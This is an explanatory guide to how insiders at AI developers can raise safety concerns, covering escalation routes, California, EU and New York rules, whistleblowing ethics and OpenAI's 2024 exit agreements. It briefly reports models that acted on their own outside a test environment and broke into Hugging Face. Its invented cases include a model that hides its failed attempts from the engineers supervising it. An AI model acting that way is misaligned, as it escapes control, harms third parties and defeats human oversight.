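# How Insiders at AI Companies Can Escalate Safety Concerns, Legitimately and Illegitimately

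## Who the insiders are and which routes are open to them

An insider at an AI company is anyone who knows things about its work that the public does not: an employee, a contractor, a board member, or an outside specialist whom the company has allowed to test a model. If an insider comes to believe that the company is acting dangerously, for instance by preparing to release a model that failed a safety test, they have to decide whom to tell and how much to say. Internal escalation means taking the concern to successively higher or more independent people within the company. Whistleblowing is a broader term for any disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by an insider to someone who may be able to act on it, inside or outside the company.

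Outsiders see little of what happens at the few companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, found "systemic opacity" in the industry, including a lack of public information about safety practices and testing before release. Some dangers can also arise before release, while a developer is using a new model only internally. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer, argues that insiders are vital for spotting these dangers and are probably the only way for regulators to learn whether a company keeps its voluntary safety promises.

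A power to inspect is most useful to an authority that knows where to look, and a recent incident supports this. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The EU gained the power to demand access to models on 2 August, only days after the break-in. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time.

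Developers have both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy. Executives fear that staff will give away trade secrets in the name of whistleblowing, or that the company will become unmanageable. Some information would also be dangerous if it got out. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for company staff, explains that the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to keep channels open for staff concerns and to protect their models from theft by insiders. A developer that monitors employees' access to sensitive files may therefore be meeting a safety duty.

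### What each insider knows, can do and owes

Employees know the most, but each usually sees only part of what is happening. A researcher sees test results, a security engineer sees who could copy a model, and a policy officer sees what the company tells governments. They may not know whether someone elsewhere has already dealt with the problem. They have little formal power beyond objecting, declining to sign off, or reporting. They owe the employer loyalty and confidentiality in return for access, and many in the United States work "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. Contractors may see the same material with less protection. California's vetoed AI safety bill of 2024 would have counted contractors and subcontractors as employees for whistleblowing purposes, but its successor, now in force, uses a narrower definition.

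Directors can question executives, demand documents, and in most companies replace the chief executive, but they meet only occasionally and rely heavily on management for information. They owe duties of care and loyalty to the organisation rather than to the people who run it, so asking hard questions about a risky release is part of their job.

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for information. Under the EU code, they should get enough access to assess the risks, which may include a version of the model with minimal safeguards and the model's written reasoning. The code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. Evaluators have no vote on the release. Their influence depends on their findings, whether they are allowed to publish them, and whether they endorse the developer's safety claims. Their contract sets their obligations to the developer, and they may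 hesitate to anger a company whose cooperation they will need for the next model.

### The routes in order

An insider with a concern can take it down any of seven routes. They run roughly from the least drastic to the most.

1. A conversation with a manager, or with the colleague who is responsible for the matter. This costs little, and it often reveals a fact that the insider lacked.
2. A formal internal channel, such as a hotline or a compliance office, which creates a record and obliges somebody to answer.
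3. The board of directors or one of its committees, which can overrule the executives.
4. A public authority, such as a state attorney general or the European AI Office. For many such reports the law forbids retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other harm to someone for having raised a concern. A report with that shield is a protected disclosure.
5. Resignation with a public statement. The speaker gives up a salary and any further view of the problem, and old contracts can still bind. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, published a critical memoir, the company enforced an arbitration clause that barred Wynn-Williams from promoting it.
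6. A leak, which is the disclosure of confidential information to someone whom neither the company nor the law has authorised to receive it. The usual recipient is a journalist.
7. Theft or sabotage: copying a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, with which anyone can run it), or damaging the company's systems so as to stop the work.

Insiders don't have to try these routes in order. A director starts at the third, and an outside evaluator has no manager at the developer to talk to. California's statute lists both authorities and supervisors as people staff may report to, and doesn't require staff to try the supervisor first. In practice, most people still seem to start with the earlier routes. The Transformer article, written by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, describes a common pattern in which people raise the concern informally, usually more than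 once, then try the official channel, and go to the press only when that fails. This is one reporter's experience, and it leaves out people whose concerns the company resolved, since they had no reason to contact a reporter.

### Three meanings of "legitimate"

People who argue over whether an insider acted legitimately often mean different things by the word. They may mean that the company permits the act, that the law protects it, or that it is morally justified.

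Suppose that a safety engineer at a large Californian developer finds that the company skipped a test it had publicly promised to run. Company rules require staff to clear all outside contact with the legal department, but the engineer sends a memo to the state's Attorney General without asking. The company has not permitted this, but the law protects it, and the company may not enforce its rule against such a report. Now suppose that the engineer only shows the memo to a teammate who has no authority over the matter. Company policy may well allow that, but the teammate is not among the recipients listed in California's AI statute, so the statute's special protection does not apply. Giving the memo to a newspaper would be neither permitted by the company's rules nor protected by that statute. It might still be morally right, for example if the danger was grave and the Attorney General had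 done nothing for months. A disclosure can also be permitted and protected but morally wrong, for example if the engineer attaches instructions for making a pathogen when one sentence about the missing test would have been enough.

For an insider weighing their personal risk, a route is legitimate if the law protects it or the developer's rules allow it. Whether a route that meets neither condition can be morally justified is a separate, harder question.

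### Four questions to put to any route

Routes differ in whether the recipient can act on a concern. A colleague may agree with it but be unable to delay a release. A board can delay one, and so can a regulator in some places. A journalist cannot order a delay, but publicity may move people who can. The right person inside a company is not always easy to find, though regulation gives some help. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four responsibilities that a developer under the code must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The developer must describe the allocation in its safety documents, so an insider there should be able to find out who is responsible for what.

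One test of a route is whether it discloses more than the recipient needs. To show that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, an insider may need only the date, the model's name and the text of the promise. The full test logs could reveal trade secrets or hazardous details without strengthening the case. A narrow disclosure does less harm if the concern proves mistaken, and it is harder for the company to present as theft.

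Insiders have an obligation to try lesser steps first, but it weakens as the danger gets closer. California's rules on companies' own reports work the same way. A developer has fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An insider has a good reason to skip the manager if a release is due tomorrow, but not if the aim is just to avoid an awkward conversation.

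Some steps are easier to undo than others. An insider can drop an internal complaint or correct a report to a regulator. A resignation is hard to take back, and a published document cannot be recalled. Copying weights cannot be undone either, because nobody can show that a deleted copy was the only one. The question of whether a step can be undone matters more when the insider knows only some of the facts, because that is when they are most likely to be wrong. Stealing weights does badly on nearly all of these questions. It takes far more than any recipient needs to judge a danger, it cannot be reversed, and it may create a second danger.

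### Safety frameworks and the laws that back them

An insider's case is stronger when it rests on a written commitment, because others can check a claim that the company skipped a test it had promised more easily than a claim that it is being reckless. The main source of such commitments is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, found that under all nine the developer writes a framework, publishes it (often with redactions), assesses the risks of each model and takes measures to reduce them. These commitments used to be voluntary, like those that twenty companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but legislators have since turned many of them into legal duties.

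California did so with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Large developers, those that also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, have stricter duties. They must publish a framework and follow it, and Kodama and Chen point out that a company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of models. The law defines a catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come through weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes and cyberattacks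 that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

The EU AI Act covers smaller models than California's SB 53. Its strictest tier for models begins at 10²⁵ operations, and the European AI Office can add smaller models that it considers risky enough. *Article 55* of the Act applies to models with "systemic risk", which includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold in May 2026 and around fifteen more between the European and Californian thresholds. An insider at a developer whose largest model falls between the two can cite the European duties but not SB 53. The Act's rules for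 models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signatories must manage four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. SB 53 does not cover harmful manipulation, so an employee who fears that a model is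 manipulating its users at scale has a stronger basis for a report in Europe than in California. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation of new models, with exceptions, such as for models similar to one already judged safe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. After amendments in March 2026, it closely resembles SB 53, with the same revenue threshold for large developers and the same duty to publish and follow a framework. It requires more detail in the framework and allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. But legislators removed an early version's whistleblower protections, so staff in New York will have to rely on other laws for protection. Illinois has since passed a law that does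 protect whistleblowers and, from 2028, will require a yearly independent audit of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

All three state laws rely mainly on disclosure and leave the choice of safety measures largely to the developer. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a published framework constrains a company only if someone can tell when the company departs from it, and insiders are best placed to notice. The state laws may also be short-lived. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 US senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Whether SB 53's protection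 for staff survived would depend on how Congress worded the override.

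## Deciding whether a concern justifies escalation

A safety concern often starts as unease about something small, such as a test result that nobody mentions again or a press release that does not match what the team saw. Other people cannot check a feeling, so the insider has to turn it into a claim. A useful written claim states what the insider saw, what they infer from it, what harm could follow, how soon it could happen, and what innocent explanation remains.

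Suppose an engineer opens the release record for a new model and finds no result for the biological weapons test that the company promised in its safety framework to run before every release. The engineer has seen an empty field and is only inferring that nobody ran the test. The possible harm is that the model helps someone make a pathogen, and the release is ten days away. But another team may have put the result in a restricted folder because it is hazardous, or the framework may let the company reuse the result from a similar model. Asking the person who runs the tests would probably settle the matter. Before hearing back, the engineer can accurately report that the record had no result on 3 March, but a claim that the company is hiding a dangerous model could turn out to be false.

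The usual legal standard is reasonable belief, so the insider does not have to be certain. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting such laws, defines this as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in equivalent circumstances. A specialist in biological risk can therefore rely on signs that would mean nothing to a layperson, but should also know the ordinary reasons why a result might be missing.

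### Four sample concerns

Concerns about AI developers differ in how much an outsider could check. Four invented cases cover most of the range.

An insider may believe that their company has made a false public statement about catastrophic risk. For example, a company announces that its new model adds no serious risk of helping anyone build a weapon, but a researcher has read an internal evaluation that found the opposite. Anyone who has both documents can compare them, so the exact words and dates matter most. If there is an innocent explanation, it is usually that the evaluation tested a different version of the model, such as one without its safeguards or an earlier one that the company never released.

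In the engineer's case, a test was skipped although the safety framework requires it, so the framework provides the standard for judging the concern. The open questions are whether the framework contains an exception and whether the test was important. A missing biological weapons test is serious, but a form filed two days late may violate the same framework without endangering anyone.

A serious danger may break no rule. Suppose a team finds that a model in internal use sometimes hides its failed attempts from the engineers who supervise it. The company's safety framework has no test for this, no law mentions it, and managers still plan to give the model more access. Because the insider can't point to a broken rule, they must show how often the behaviour occurs, whether others can reproduce it, and how it could lead to serious harm. A fault in the logging software might also explain why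 the attempts appear to be hidden.

Suppose executives bring a release forward because a rival is about to launch. They argue that the world is safer if a careful company stays in front, but an employee thinks the race itself is the danger and the company should slow down. Both sides may accept the same facts and differ only in their forecasts and values, so no document or experiment can show that the executives are wrong. The employee can argue the case internally or leave. But if the hurry leads someone to skip a promised test or mislead the public, the employee should report that act instead of the strategy.

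Ganz and Koch point out that whistleblower statutes often protect only reports of legal violations, and that few American states also protect reports of substantial dangers that involve no violation. Philosophers of business have worked on the separate moral question for decades.

### De George's conditions

Most of that work assumes whistleblowing needs justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, many writers think employees owe their firm some loyalty, which a serious enough reason can outweigh. Others reply that a job is only an exchange of labour for money and creates no such duty. Even on that view, an insider would need a reason to break a promise of confidentiality or to release information that could hurt third parties.

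The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test. It concerns disclosure outside the normal chain of command, and it has five conditions, which TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* sets out for engineering students:

1. The organisation will do serious and considerable harm to the public through its product or policy.
2. The insider has reported the threat to their immediate superior and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
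3. The insider has exhausted the other internal procedures, or used as many of them as the danger to others and their own safety make reasonable.
4. The insider has, or can get, evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The insider has good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost.

Under this test, whistleblowing is permissible when the first three conditions are met and obligatory when all five are. An insider may therefore speak out without evidence that would convince an outsider, which helps someone who can see a danger but cannot copy the proof. But a mistaken disclosure at an AI company could itself spread hazardous information, so an insider there has good reason to treat the fourth condition, which calls for such evidence, as a requirement for any public disclosure.

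De George's conditions work well for the danger that breaks no rule, because they concern harm rather than legality. The dispute over racing doesn't meet them, since reasonable and impartial observers disagree about it. The skipped test meets them only if the missing result matters for public safety. The false statement fits them awkwardly, because lying about an evaluation is serious even if the model is harmless, but in that case the first condition is not met.

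### Davis's objections and the complicity view

The philosopher Michael Davis thought cases like this were too common to be exceptions. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he argued that De George's theory conflicts with what we know about real whistleblowers in three ways. The theory obliges people to act only when the personal sacrifice is reasonable, but many of those we admire suffered greatly and felt they had no choice. It requires a harm to prevent, but some whistleblowers reveal wrongs after the harm has happened, as the engineer Roger Boisjoly did when he testified about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. It also requires a good prospect of success, though whistleblowers often fail to prevent anything.

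Davis's alternative starts from complicity, meaning a person's own contribution to a wrong. Kenyon's *Repercussions and responsibility* lists its six conditions. The insider must have learned of the problem through their work for the organisation, belong to it voluntarily, and believe that it is doing something morally wrong. They must also believe that their work contributes to the wrong, which will probably continue unless they speak. Both beliefs must be justified, and both must be true. Someone who meets all six conditions has a duty to speak, even if speaking will not prevent any harm.

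This explains the false statement much better. A researcher whose evaluation the company misreported has helped make the deception credible, whether or not the model ever hurts anyone. A payroll clerk who overhears the same story has contributed almost nothing, so Davis's theory would hardly oblige the clerk to act. De George's might, if the clerk could get evidence and prevent a disaster. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* argues that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to resist wrongdoing and therefore in their responsibility for it. At an AI company, the person who signs the safety report is therefore more responsible than the person who maintains the servers.

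Davis's view also has gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it applies only to current insiders, so it gives a safety researcher who resigned last month no duty to reveal a danger that only they understand. The harm that De George emphasises would still give that researcher a reason to speak. Davis's requirement that the insider's beliefs be true is also hard to apply before speaking out, since the insider can check only whether the evidence supports them.

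Defenders of De George reply that the mismatches come from misunderstanding the theory or misreading cases such as Challenger. Davis had already conceded part of this, accepting that a false official record of a disaster is in a sense a harm, and that the theory presents its conditions as sufficient, not necessary. Justified whistleblowing that doesn't meet them therefore doesn't refute the theory, but the theory gives an insider no guidance when a condition isn't met. In practice, De George's theory helps an insider judge whether a disclosure would do enough good, while Davis's helps them judge whether they can keep doing their job without speaking up.

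Neither theory addresses the insider's personal circumstances in much detail. Kenyon argues that the duty to speak should be weaker for people whose position exposes them to worse consequences. Ganz and Koch note, for example, that many AI company staff in the United States are not citizens and could lose their visas along with their jobs. De George's fifth condition can account for this difference, since a risk that is reasonable for a wealthy senior researcher may be unreasonable for a new hire on a work visa.

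### When there may be no time to go through internal channels

De George's third condition requires only as many internal steps as the danger makes reasonable, though it is often shortened to "exhaust internal channels first". The reason to report internally first is that the company may be able to correct itself. Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, contrast two views of whistleblowing, as an extraordinary last resort and as an ordinary duty that helps an organisation notice and repair its own failures. Jing (2024), in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, objects that the second view relies on organisations that are already open and work well. An insider has little reason to expect a correction if, for example, the hotline reports to the executive who ordered the shortcut. Kenyon adds that an internal report can silence a concern while still exposing the person who raised it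 to punishment.

A practical test is to compare how soon the harm could occur with how soon someone on a given escalation route could stop it. If a release is ten days away and the insider's manager returns from leave in two, the manager is still a sensible first person to tell. If the release is only a day away, the insider can tell the manager and, at the same time, whoever can delay the release.

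Reporting a concern outside the company is not always faster than raising it internally. Ganz and Koch report that the EU's whistleblowing directive gives an authority seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to provide substantive feedback. An authority that takes the full time allowed will not stop a release planned for later that week, but a board member might. Urgency is therefore a reason to go straight to someone with the power to act, who may well be inside the company. It is a poor reason to publish something, unless only publicity could work in time.

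### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful insider can be wrong, and the risk of a mistaken disclosure grows with the number of people who could make one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, even if the others disagree. If each person acts on their own judgement, the person most optimistic about the step decides for the whole group.

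Suppose 20 insiders know about a hazardous finding, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that it should be published, the chance that all 20 refrain is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 64%. In general, if *N* people each independently have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

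In this example, Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants the common good and is as likely to underestimate the value of acting as to overestimate it. The group still acts too often, because one person's overestimate is enough for the action to happen. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that the same thing happens at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

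Bostrom and colleagues give a real case that resembles a leak. Until the late 1970s, as far as anyone knows, only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues use the case to show that one group's decision to publish was enough to reveal the secret, even though everyone else who knew it had kept it. They do not say that the magazine was wrong.

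"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that each person become less willing to act alone. People can pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They can each raise their own bar for acting, by asking what they would believe if their estimate turned out to be the most favourable in the group. Or they can leave the decision to a vote, a law or an institution, while still holding their own opinion. In a simple version of the paper's model, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the benefit looks greater than zero. If four people are each able to act, each should go ahead only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in their estimates.

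The curse is therefore a much stronger reason not to publish than not to report to someone with authority. If 20 insiders each have a 5% chance of sending the board a mistaken warning, the board will probably get at least one and spend some hours finding out that nothing is wrong. The decision about what to do stays with the board. But if an insider makes the same mistake and publishes instructions for a pathogen on the internet, no one can reverse it.

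### When everyone stays silent

The opposite failure is that nobody reports a problem when somebody should. Suppose five people saw a company fake a safety test, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The table shows how both risks change with the number of people who know.

| People who know | Chance that at least one makes a harmful disclosure (5% each) | Chance that nobody makes a needed report (10% each) |
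|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 5 | 23% | 59% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% |
| 20 | 64% | 12% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.5% |

Silence is the greater worry when only a few people know a secret, but a rash disclosure becomes more likely as more people learn of it. The percentages are invented, however, and they hide an important difference between the two failures. Bostrom and colleagues model people as making honest mistakes in either direction. On that model, if reporting were right, each of the five witnesses would have a better than even chance of seeing that, and the chance that all five would stay silent would be below about 3%. A chance of reporting as low as 10% per person makes sense only if something other than misjudgement, such as fear, holds people back.

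Both calculations also assume that each person decides independently, which insiders at one company seldom do. They read the same memos, trust the same experts and hear the same rumours about what happened to the last person who complained. Canada's Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner's *The Sound of Silence* (2016) examines fear of reprisal as a reason why public servants do not report wrongdoing, and a fear that everyone shares can silence all of them at once. Shared influences make rash disclosure less likely but silence more likely. In the extreme case, where all the insiders always decide alike, the chance of a harmful disclosure among 20 people falls from 64% to 5%, while the chance that all five witnesses stay silent rises from 59% to 90%. Witnesses may also assume that someone else has already reported, so each one's 10% chance of reporting may shrink as the group grows.

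Critics think the unilateralist's curse is a smaller problem than people staying silent. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, stresses that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede it is not clear that history would have gone better if people had followed their advice. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War. Most others with access presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders. The second answer is weak as practical guidance, because an insider who may choose the voters can nearly always choose a group that agrees with them. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that their advice would do harm where people are already too reluctant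 to act alone.

An insider can learn a lot by asking why colleagues with the same information have not acted. Their inaction is a reason for doubt if they looked at the evidence and think the danger is small, but it is not evidence either way if they agree the danger is serious and are staying silent because they fear for their jobs.

### Testing one's judgement without revealing secrets

The easiest person to ask is a colleague who already has access to the same material, since the conversation discloses no new material to them. It helps to ask them to argue for the innocent explanation. Writing down beforehand what answer would settle the matter also helps, because it is easy to find a reason to stay worried after a reassuring reply. But colleagues share the company's assumptions, which weakens this check, and some may report the conversation to a manager.

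An outsider does not share those assumptions but cannot see the evidence. The insider can often still get useful advice by asking a general question. For example, the engineer with the empty test record can ask whether a model's biological risk result remains valid after further training, without naming the company or the model. A lawyer can answer other questions, such as what the insider may safely say and to whom. Ganz and Koch refer insiders to a list of lawyers who take AI cases without charge. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that Koch founded, keeps the list.

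AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service for insiders who are not sure whether their technical worry is justified. The insider sends a question anonymously, without confidential information, and works with the service to choose independent experts, who reply through a secure platform. OAISIS (2024), the group that launched the service, said it would vet each question first and that users could ask about technical safety, misuse, cybersecurity, company practices and lobbying. An insider worried about the model that hides its failed attempts might ask how often researchers have seen such behaviour elsewhere and what experiment would rule out a logging fault. From the answer, the insider could learn that the fear is unnecessary, or which evidence to look for before going to the board.

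The service has several limits. The experts know only what the question contains, so they cannot confirm that an event took place, and their answer will be one-sided if the insider's account is. An insider who removes confidential details may also remove one that would change the answer. Anonymity offers less protection if only six people in the world could have asked the question. An expert's reply is not legal advice, and the expert has no power to delay a release. Vetting a question and finding someone to answer it also takes time, so the service is a poor fit for a danger that is a day away. Most importantly, an expert can tell the engineer whether releasing a model without a certain test would be dangerous, but only someone inside the company can find out whether anyone ran the test.

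## Confidentiality agreements, trade secrets and the money at stake

An insider should find out what they have signed before telling anyone outside the company about a concern. Employees of AI developers have usually signed a confidentiality agreement on joining and accepted the terms of a share plan with each grant of equity. They have often also agreed to settle disputes by arbitration. The company may ask them to sign more papers on their last day. Directors and outside evaluators sign different contracts, which can be just as restrictive.

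The best person to read these documents is an employment lawyer who works for the insider. The company's lawyers may be honest and helpful, but their client is the company. A first meeting should settle whether the confidentiality agreement exempts reports to the government and whether the insider must tell the company about them. It should also settle whether the company can cancel shares the insider has already earned or block their sale, whether the insider's right to live in the country depends on the job, and, if there are new papers to sign, how soon the offer expires. The lawyer can answer most of this from the contracts and a general description of the concern, so the insider doesn't need to take any technical documents from the company.

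### What each clause can forbid

People often call all of these papers "the NDA", but the clauses in them do different things.

A confidentiality or non-disclosure clause is a promise not to share information that the company keeps private. It can forbid an employee from giving unpublished test results to a newspaper or a rival. It does not cover facts that are already public, and federal agencies do not accept that it can stop anyone from reporting wrongdoing to them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, collected their positions in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, and the Department of Labor both regard contract terms that block such reports as unenforceable.

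A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. A former employee who has signed one may be barred from calling a release reckless, even if every fact behind that opinion has been in the news. Sometimes the promise is mutual, and the company may not criticise the employee either.

An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration is usually private, and an arbitrator can order someone to keep a promise of silence, so the clause can make the other two clauses easier to enforce, though it doesn't itself forbid anyone to speak. It also doesn't stop a government agency from investigating, because the agency never signed the contract. Ganz and Koch recommend that lawmakers ban companies from forcing whistleblowers into arbitration before they can seek relief under the law.

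Suppose a researcher leaves an AI developer. The confidentiality clause forbids them from publishing an internal evaluation. The non-disparagement clause is an obstacle if they want to argue, from the company's own announcements, that it allowed too little time for testing. If the company dismissed them for complaining, the arbitration clause affects where they can bring a claim.

### Why developers want secrecy

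A developer may spend months and a lot of computing time finding a better way to train a model, but an employee could explain the method to a competitor in a paragraph. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue for stronger legal protection in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, but accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees steal important technical secrets and give them to competitors. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals also has a safety reason to keep its lead.

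Foreign intelligence services are also interested in model weights and training methods. An employee may write a memo about a security weakness to get it fixed, but a thief could use the same memo to steal the weights. Some safety documents are dangerous in themselves. The log from testing a model on biological weapons may contain the questions that got the model to help and the answers it gave. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the company fixes those safeguards. Secrecy may also help staff write more openly about failures, because they don't expect to read their words in a newspaper.

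These are good reasons for confidentiality, but much weaker reasons for blocking a confidential report to an official, even though a government office can also suffer a leak or a break-in. They hardly support a non-disparagement clause, because the confidentiality clause already covers the secrets. Companies use non-disparagement clauses mainly to protect their reputation and avoid public quarrels with people who leave.

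### OpenAI's exit agreements

A 2024 dispute at OpenAI showed how a company can make staff choose between criticising it and keeping money they have already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, had quit by mid-April after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. He gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth rather than promise not to criticise OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, an online account of the departures. He still had a duty of confidentiality, so he was free to criticise the company but not to disclose its confidential information.

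The public learned the terms of the exit agreement on 17 May, when Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Equity vests when an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and staff at technology companies normally regard vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid.

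OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. On 22 May Vox published documents that made this last claim harder to accept:

- A termination letter told departing staff to sign a release within 60 days in order to keep their vested units. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had signed it.
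- The founding documents of the company that handled OpenAI's equity let it reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion". They also let it choose who could take part in share sales. Altman had signed them in April 2023.
- In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When employees asked for more time to find a lawyer, company representatives pushed back and warned that not signing could affect their equity.

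Altman may not have read every clause he signed. But Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before the story broke, so the company had known of the problem for weeks before it apologised.

One former employee refused to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent new papers in which it no longer threatened to cancel the equity, but warned that anyone who didn't sign would be unable to sell in future company-run share sales. When asked about this, a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. The spokesperson said the company did not expect this to change, but did not promise that it wouldn't.

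By 23 May OpenAI had largely retreated. It said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. It also wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. On those terms Kokotajlo would have kept his equity. He later campaigned publicly for a "right to warn" about AI. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. A reader's comment on the online account *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out that outsiders could not tell who had been left out, because people still bound by the agreement could not say so. According to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a company spokesperson said in August that OpenAI had voided the provisions for all current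 and former employees.

### SEC Rule 21F-17 and the complaint against OpenAI

OpenAI's retreat left open whether the agreements had been legal. In July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers revealed that they had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. They relied on a rule that an agreement can violate even if the company never enforces it.

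eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, from the official online code of federal regulations, gives the text of Rule 21F-17. No one may "take any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement against such a report counts as impeding it, and so does threatening to enforce one. There is an exception for certain information that lawyers hold about their clients. The rule also allows SEC staff to talk directly to a director or employee who has contacted them, without asking the company's lawyers first.

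In 2015, the engineering contractor KBR became the first company to pay a penalty over such an agreement. It had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of nobody whom the warning had stopped from speaking, but KBR still paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. The SEC has since enforced the rule against several private companies, according to ACC, an association of company lawyers, so a developer is not exempt just because its shares do not trade on a stock exchange.

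The OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff waive the rewards the law offers whistleblowers. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). On 1 August Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements, every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation. OpenAI replied publicly that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had already changed its documents.

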